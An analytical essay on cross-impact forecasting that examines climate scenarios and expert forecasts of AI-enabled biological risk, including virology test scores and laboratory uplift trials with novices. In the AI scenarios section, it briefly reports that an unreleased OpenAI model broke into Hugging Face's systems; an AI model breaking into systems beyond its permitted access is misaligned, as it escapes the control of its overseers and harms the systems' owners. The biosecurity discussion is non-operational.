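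Consistent answers can still be wrong, but nobody can check these against what happened, because the respondents were estimating what would follow an invented war in Baluchistan. The real crisis began in December 1979, six months after Schindler finished, when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

### Climate scenarios and hindsight

The UN's climate panel published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse-gas emissions in 2000, grouped into four families, each with its own story of how the world might develop. Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, analysed the logic of these stories with cross-impact balances (CIB), which replaces probabilities with scores. They found that the panel's scenarios underrepresented carbon-intensive futures.

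Events appeared to confirm the cross-impact results. Growth in carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 1% a year in the 1990s to nearly 3% a year between 2000 and 2010, largely because China was burning far more coal. By 2007, climate researchers had noticed that emissions were growing faster than in even the most fossil-heavy scenario from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

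But Schweizer and Kriegler published in 2012, when anyone working on climate change knew about the coal boom. That knowledge could have influenced which factors seemed important and how strongly coal seemed to fit with economic growth. The finding is therefore at least partly hindsight, as with the missile trial. It also fits the later record less well. Since 2010 emissions have grown by less than 1% a year on average, and in 2020 they were well inside the range of the panel's main scenarios.

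The finding is that the panel overlooked carbon-intensive futures that were internally consistent under its own assumptions. It was not a forecast of high emissions. CIB does not estimate probabilities, so a set of scenarios can underrepresent such futures even if the world does not end up in one. We can check the finding by examining the cross-impact scores, and emissions data can only change how important the omission looks.

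A better test would use scores from before the outcome was known. Researchers could ask people to score the matrix using only literature from before 2000, although nobody can fully set aside what they know. A language model trained only on text from before 2000 might come closer, because its training data would not cover the coal boom unless later text had slipped in. Its scores would still reflect the blind spots of that time.

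Schweizer and Brian O'Neill extended this work in 2014, using 13 factors with about 1.5 million possible combinations. They wanted a small set of social and economic pathways that differed in how hard it would be to cut emissions or adapt to a warmer climate. CIB has a clear advantage here over a group of writers, who could not read through that many combinations and would tend to write the few stories that came to mind. It is not yet known whether the selected pathways resemble the real future, because researchers use such pathways to explore the whole century.

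### What reviewers have found

For *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, Thomas Scherer reviewed more than 100 books and articles for fp21, a US organisation that promotes the use of evidence in foreign policy. He found strong evidence for statistical prediction and for forecasting by trained people whose accuracy is measured. He found little evidence for foresight, in which participants work through possible futures to improve their planning. People in that field have shown little interest in measuring accuracy, and many say that prediction isn't their aim. The colleague who introduced Scherer's review calls this lack of evidence a yellow light rather than a red one, which seems fair, because few people have looked for evidence.

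Cross-impact analysis falls between his categories. CIB is closer to foresight, while Gordon's version makes numerical forecasts. Gordon's version grew out of the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous estimates after seeing the group's results. According to Scherer, Delphi improves accuracy, although quicker group methods do about as well. Experts' initial probabilities in a cross-impact study may therefore deserve some trust, but there is no comparable evidence for the links that the method adds.

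Gordon called the advantage of conditional judgements "unproved". He ended his 1994 account by asking whether they are any easier or more accurate, and thought the question still needed research. If breaking a forecast into links doesn't make it more accurate, the method may still help people organise their thoughts, as the CIA's analysts found, but its final probabilities deserve no more weight than a direct estimate from the same experts.

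Research outside cross-impact analysis shows why a forecasting method needs repeated testing. A CIA-sponsored task force built a statistical model of political instability using data up to 1994. The model identified 86% of the cases of instability over the next ten years, but only 35% in 2005–2014. A cross-impact matrix that did well once could also become less accurate, possibly within a few years in a field such as AI-enabled biology.

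High accuracy can also mean very little when the predicted events are rare. A US Defense Department project reported over 90% accuracy in predicting several types of conflict. For rare events such as rebellions, simply predicting that next year would be the same as this year was also over 90% accurate. The useful comparison was on years when something changed. The best model predicted 56% of those changes, while the no-change rule by definition predicted none. Assessors of convergence care most about change, so they would need the same kind of comparison.

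A forecast with a date can still be too vague to check. In 2009 an EU exercise asked 270 experts to rate 370 possible developments. They thought surveillance sensors were likely to spread widely around the world by 2020, and that a major war was unlikely by then. The first forecast was clearly right. Whether the second was right depends on whether Syria's civil war counts as "major", since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came two years after the deadline. Neither rating accounted for links between developments, although cheap sensors and a war could plainly affect each other.

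### AI scenarios

AI forecasts have the same problem. *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence and the question of control* (Kyle Kilian, Christopher Ventura and Mark Bailey, 2023) reports a survey of public- and private-sector experts on how likely and how serious various AI developments would be. The experts were more confident about a world of many interacting AI systems than about one with a single powerful agent. They were also concerned about systems that pursue the wrong goals or seek influence.

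Parts of the experts' assessment have begun to look right. Many companies now sell AI agents, and in 2026 one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which is roughly the sort of event that would worry these experts. But it was fairly safe to guess in 2023 that several companies would offer agents, and one incident can't show that the experts judged the risk correctly. To score their ratings, we would need a date for each development and a rule for deciding whether it had happened. The longer-term scenarios, in which AI systems take control from people, can't be checked yet.

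### How to test the method

A forecasting tournament could answer Gordon's question without waiting decades. Organisers would choose perhaps 50 events that should be settled within two years, each with a date and a clear rule for deciding the outcome. Half the participants would estimate the events directly. The other half would also estimate the links between events, and a program would calculate their final probabilities.

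Both groups would have to spend the same amount of time. Scherer reports a study in which untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing and those with an hour's training were 41% more accurate than random guessing. Forecasters who spend longer on a question also tend to do better. Filling in a matrix takes hours, so a cross-impact group might forecast more accurately only because its members had thought harder, and an hour of training might have helped them just as much. A third group that got the extra hours but no matrix would show whether the extra time explained the result.

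Such a tournament would still miss one of the four failures, because it would score only the events on the organisers' list. To measure what a list leaves out, each team would have to write its own list at the start. After two years, people who had not seen the lists would name the ten events that had mattered most in that domain, and the organisers would count how many each team had included. If some teams began from a technology and others from a domain such as banking or public health, the organisers could also compare which starting point had missed more.

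## Conditional forecasts of biological risk from AI

Nobody seems to have run such a tournament, but forecasters have estimated several links between AI and biological risk, and other researchers have since measured some of what those estimates assumed. The estimates are conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of an outcome assuming that a stated event happens. For example, an expert's estimate of how likely an epidemic would be if AI reached a certain ability fills in one cell of a cross-impact matrix.

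### The 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters on whether language models could lead to an epidemic. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) published the results as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The experts included academics from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks that work on biosecurity. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The institute invited the generalists, known as superforecasters, because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

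Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then made the same estimate for 13 scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached a certain ability in the first quarter of 2026. They also estimated how much safeguards would help if AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a live disease-causing virus.

| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
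|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users from getting around a model's refusals, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts forecast that these would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% in the scenario where half of non-experts could make a virus. The study's abstract gives the 0.4% straight after the 1.5% forecast for an AI that matches virologists on the test, so a reader could easily mistake it for the risk from such an AI with safeguards in place.

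A risk of 0.3% a year amounts to one such epidemic about every 330 years, and 1.5% to one about every 67 years. At 100,000 or more deaths per epidemic, the difference of 1.2 percentage points averages at least 1,200 additional deaths a year.

### Checking the cell against Gordon's limits

In Gordon's procedure, the test result would multiply the odds of an epidemic by about 5.1. For an event this rare, that is almost the same as multiplying the probability by five.

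We can also check whether the two figures fit together. If the baseline already allows for the chance that AI reaches the stated level, Gordon's upper limit is the baseline divided by that chance. So 1.5% is possible only if the chance is at most 0.3 / 1.5 = 20%. An expert who thought AI was more likely than that to match the virologists by early 2026 would have contradicted the baseline. (The medians combine the answers of different people, so they needn't obey the rule exactly.)

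The experts pass this check because most of them expected AI to take much longer to reach the level. If an expert gave AI a 10% chance of reaching it, half of the 0.3% baseline risk would come from this unlikely development (0.1 × 1.5% = 0.15%). The other half would come from futures in which AI doesn't reach the level.

The forecast with safeguards depends on both AI's ability and the safeguards, so it has no cell in a matrix of pairs. The medians fill three of the four cells in a table like the invented one for technologies A and B. The missing cell is the risk with safeguards but without the AI ability. Without it, we can't tell how much of the safeguards' benefit comes from blocking what AI adds and how much from making epidemics less likely regardless of AI.

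### What the virology test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment has failed. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and they left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would get a five-statement question right about one time in 32. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts got 22% right when they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI and colleagues.

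In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). The survey used a different standard, matching the best of five teams. The institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that helped create the test, and found that o3 had met that standard too as of April 2025. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. The institute thinks AI has probably also met another of the survey's conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

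A test score is easier to check than most conditions in a cross-impact study, but its meaning still depends on which questions were counted and what the test measures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places a model called Beam among the best on the test, but only on the 107 questions that don't require images. The report also states that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

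### The date was wrong, but the link is untested

The respondents got the date wrong for o3, which is one of the four ways a cross-impact forecast can fail. That mistake has no direct bearing on the 1.5%, which was an estimate of what would follow if the condition were met. Because the condition was met, we will at least be able to compare that estimate with an outcome once 2028 is over.

One year without an epidemic would settle very little, though, because it is almost equally likely at either risk (99.7% and 98.5%). About 57 such years, at constant risk, would favour the lower figure by two to one. An epidemic in 2028 would favour the higher figure by five to one, but investigators would still have to find out whether AI had anything to do with it.

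A second survey by the institute, begun later in 2025 after o3 had met the condition, gives a better clue. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the risk in 2028. They defined the event slightly more broadly, including outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people. The median forecast was 0.3%. It should have been around 1.5% if the earlier respondents were right about the link and the new ones agreed with them and knew about o3.

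The new respondents may not have heard about o3, or may have been more sceptical to begin with. But I suspect the condition meant something different before it came true. People who thought AI would not match the virologists until the 2030s were probably imagining an AI that was also much better at everything else than the 2025 chatbot that matched them.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) encourages experts to work out explicitly what broader abilities a model would have if it could solve every task up to a given difficulty, and to base their risk estimates on those abilities. This is sensible because starting an epidemic takes more than answering test questions. But a forecast can be wrong if the AI passes the test without having those broader abilities.

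Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk is 1.8% if AI helps novices in the laboratory and 0.3% if it doesn't. An expert who is 80% sure that an AI with a given test score would help in the laboratory would forecast a risk of 0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 0.3% = 1.5%. If new evidence reduced the 80% to 20%, the forecast would fall to 0.6%, even though the expert would still put the risk from AI that does help at 1.8%.

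The 1.5% could also be too low. The scenario assumed that AI would reach the level in early 2026, but it did so about a year earlier. By the start of 2028, developers will have had more than two and a half years to improve on o3.

### A randomized trial in a laboratory

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with AI than a control group performs it without AI. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest trial to measure uplift in a biology laboratory, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

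The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but not AI, and 77 to a group that could use both. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks on their own, with a goal for each task but no instructions. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) modelled the core work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

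Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the data are compatible with anything from AI reducing the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

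Other measures favoured the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Someone who never starts a task is missing from every later step, so the 22 comparisons largely repeat one another.

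Participants could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. For most of the trial, these were models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-5 became available in the seventh of the eight weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last. The results were therefore six months old when they came out in February 2026 and are now well over a year old.

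### Bad hands or bad advice

People who followed the debate disagreed about why AI had helped so little. Some thought laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Others thought the models weren't good enough yet. The distinction matters for forecasting because better models would quickly fix bad advice but might do much less for people who lack laboratory skill.

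The trial offers some evidence that tacit knowledge matters. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think that AI had helped them less, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

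But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was a large part of the problem. They and other researchers from SecureBio and RAND went through the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before starting the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had asked for several items, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones.

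| Stage of the task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people who started the hands-on stage with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been more capable in the laboratory. Still, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes that kept the others from a workable plan. The newer models also cope better with badly worded questions. I therefore expect a repeat of the trial to find more uplift, though nobody can tell from the old transcripts how much.

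### Novices with AI on the same kind of test

Zhang and colleagues measured uplift with models from about the same period, but on computer-based tasks. They recruited 57 novices, gave some of them access to several AI models and limited the others to the internet. For the written questions they used only ten people without science backgrounds, who alternated between using AI and working without it.

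On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. Across all eight sets of tasks, AI raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. It multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, which Zhang and colleagues mistakenly describe as 4.16 times the accuracy.

So a novice with a chatbot could beat virologists at answering questions about laboratory problems in the same year that novices with similar chatbots struggled to solve such problems in a laboratory. Several things could explain this:

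- Experts write test questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice with a failed experiment may not know which details matter, or what to call them.
- A novice often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. An expert would notice it and ask again.
- People don't get everything out of the models. On a test of molecular biology, the best model working alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%.
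- Errors accumulate over the steps of a laboratory procedure, as they do in a chain of models. At 90% per step, only 35% of attempts would get through ten steps without a mistake.

One result from Zhang and colleagues also suggests that much of AI's help on other tasks may be finding and explaining information. For one long virology task, the researchers gave both groups the scientific paper it was based on, and the novices without AI did about as well (58%) as those with it (53%). The comparison isn't clean, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and some models refused to help with it.

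### The developers' own trials

Developers' trials are usually smaller, and most test planning on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects the published results. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The most quoted are Anthropic's from 2025. Participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with the internet alone, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. The Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic also ran a laboratory trial with eight people and found no evidence of uplift.

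Other small trials have had similar results. In 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and found that the gains from using GPT-4 were too small to distinguish from chance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared five volunteers using ChatGPT o1 with five using only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better, but the groups were too small to draw a conclusion from.

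| Trial | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Written plans | Small gain, not statistically significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A small group | Written plans | 2.53 times the score with Opus 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 | Computer tasks | About 5% correct without AI, 17% with it |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot with ChatGPT o1, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | Trend in favour of AI |
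| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | Laboratory | 6.6% finished without AI, 5.2% with it |

The results in the table measure different things, such as the score on a plan, a correct answer or a finished experiment, so they are not a range of estimates for one quantity called uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends measuring separately how much AI helps with finding information, planning, solving problems, physical work and recovering from failure, and separating the results for different kinds of user. A well-funded group may gain less from AI in relative terms because it is already capable, yet become more dangerous than a novice whose performance has tripled.

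That review is relevant to the weakest point in the laboratory evidence, which is that the large trial tested only novices. An epidemic seems more likely to start with someone who has some training than with a beginner, and a skilled person is better able to notice bad advice. Published trials have not yet measured how much AI helps trained biologists with laboratory work.

### Conditions that depend on a test score

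In the 2025 survey, the median expert forecast slightly more risk if an AI matched virologists on the test (1.5%) than if one enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus (1.25%), though the second condition sounds far worse. An expert could defend this ranking, because an AI that good at virology might also help skilled people. But I doubt that many experts think a test result is as alarming as millions of people being able to make a virus. A few months later, a group with access to o3 had a 5% success rate on a simplified version of the work needed to make one.

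A second disadvantage of test scores is that tests eventually become too easy to be useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026) used a statistical method from educational testing and found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish well between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think matter for real risks. A condition such as "AI matches the best team" has been true since April 2025, so it can't distinguish o3 from any of its much stronger successors.

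Parry and colleagues tried a better kind of condition. They asked forecasters to predict the risk in 2028 given several possible results from a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models.

| Share of the AI group that completes the core tasks | Median forecast of a major outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

These forecasts rise more slowly than the success rates. If five times as many novices succeeded, the forecast risk would a little more than double. This makes sense if much of the risk comes from laboratory accidents, which the question also covers, or from people who don't need AI's help. Measuring how many novices succeed takes months and costs far more than running a test, but forecasters can interpret the result with less guesswork.

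### How good the forecasters have been

The trial also let the institute check some forecasts. Before the results were known, its 77 respondents had predicted what share of each group would finish the core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

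The trial's designers were also too optimistic. They had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, which is partly why the trial was too small. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance, since there were only 17 virologists.

Superforecasters' record on AI progress suggests that they are not the best people to ask about AI. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, 89 of them superforecasters, forecast threats to humanity and the developments leading up to them. When the institute checked the short-term forecasts in 2025, it found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%.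 AI reached the gold medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters were also further off than experts on three other tests of AI.

Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts for most biological catastrophes too. The exception was natural disease, for which the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 0.85%. The tournament's organisers did not ask for written reasons on these questions, for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, so we can't tell why the groups disagreed.

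Across these results, superforecasters seem to lean towards predicting little change. This made them more accurate on a laboratory trial in which AI made little difference, and less accurate on tests where AI improved very fast. If they do lean this way, being closest on the trial is weak evidence that their lower estimates of biological risk are right.

Forecasters have therefore underestimated how quickly AI would pass the tests and overestimated how much the AI of 2025 would help novices. These errors partly cancel out in a forecast of overall risk, so a baseline of 0.3% could look stable for years even though both judgements behind it were wrong.

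Learning the trial's result changed respondents' forecasts only a little. Of the 65 who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their risk forecast, 30 left it alone and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasts differed much more between respondents than between rounds. In the first round, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Entering only the median in a matrix loses that information, though a method that accepts ranges, like the one by Salo and colleagues, could keep it.

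The same respondents predicted that only 7% of novices with AI would finish the core tasks in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. Half of them predicted between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. That range looks too narrow to me, and they made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many participants had started with an unworkable plan. A repeat with 2026 models would test the range and show which of the forecasts that depend on the trial's outcome applies.
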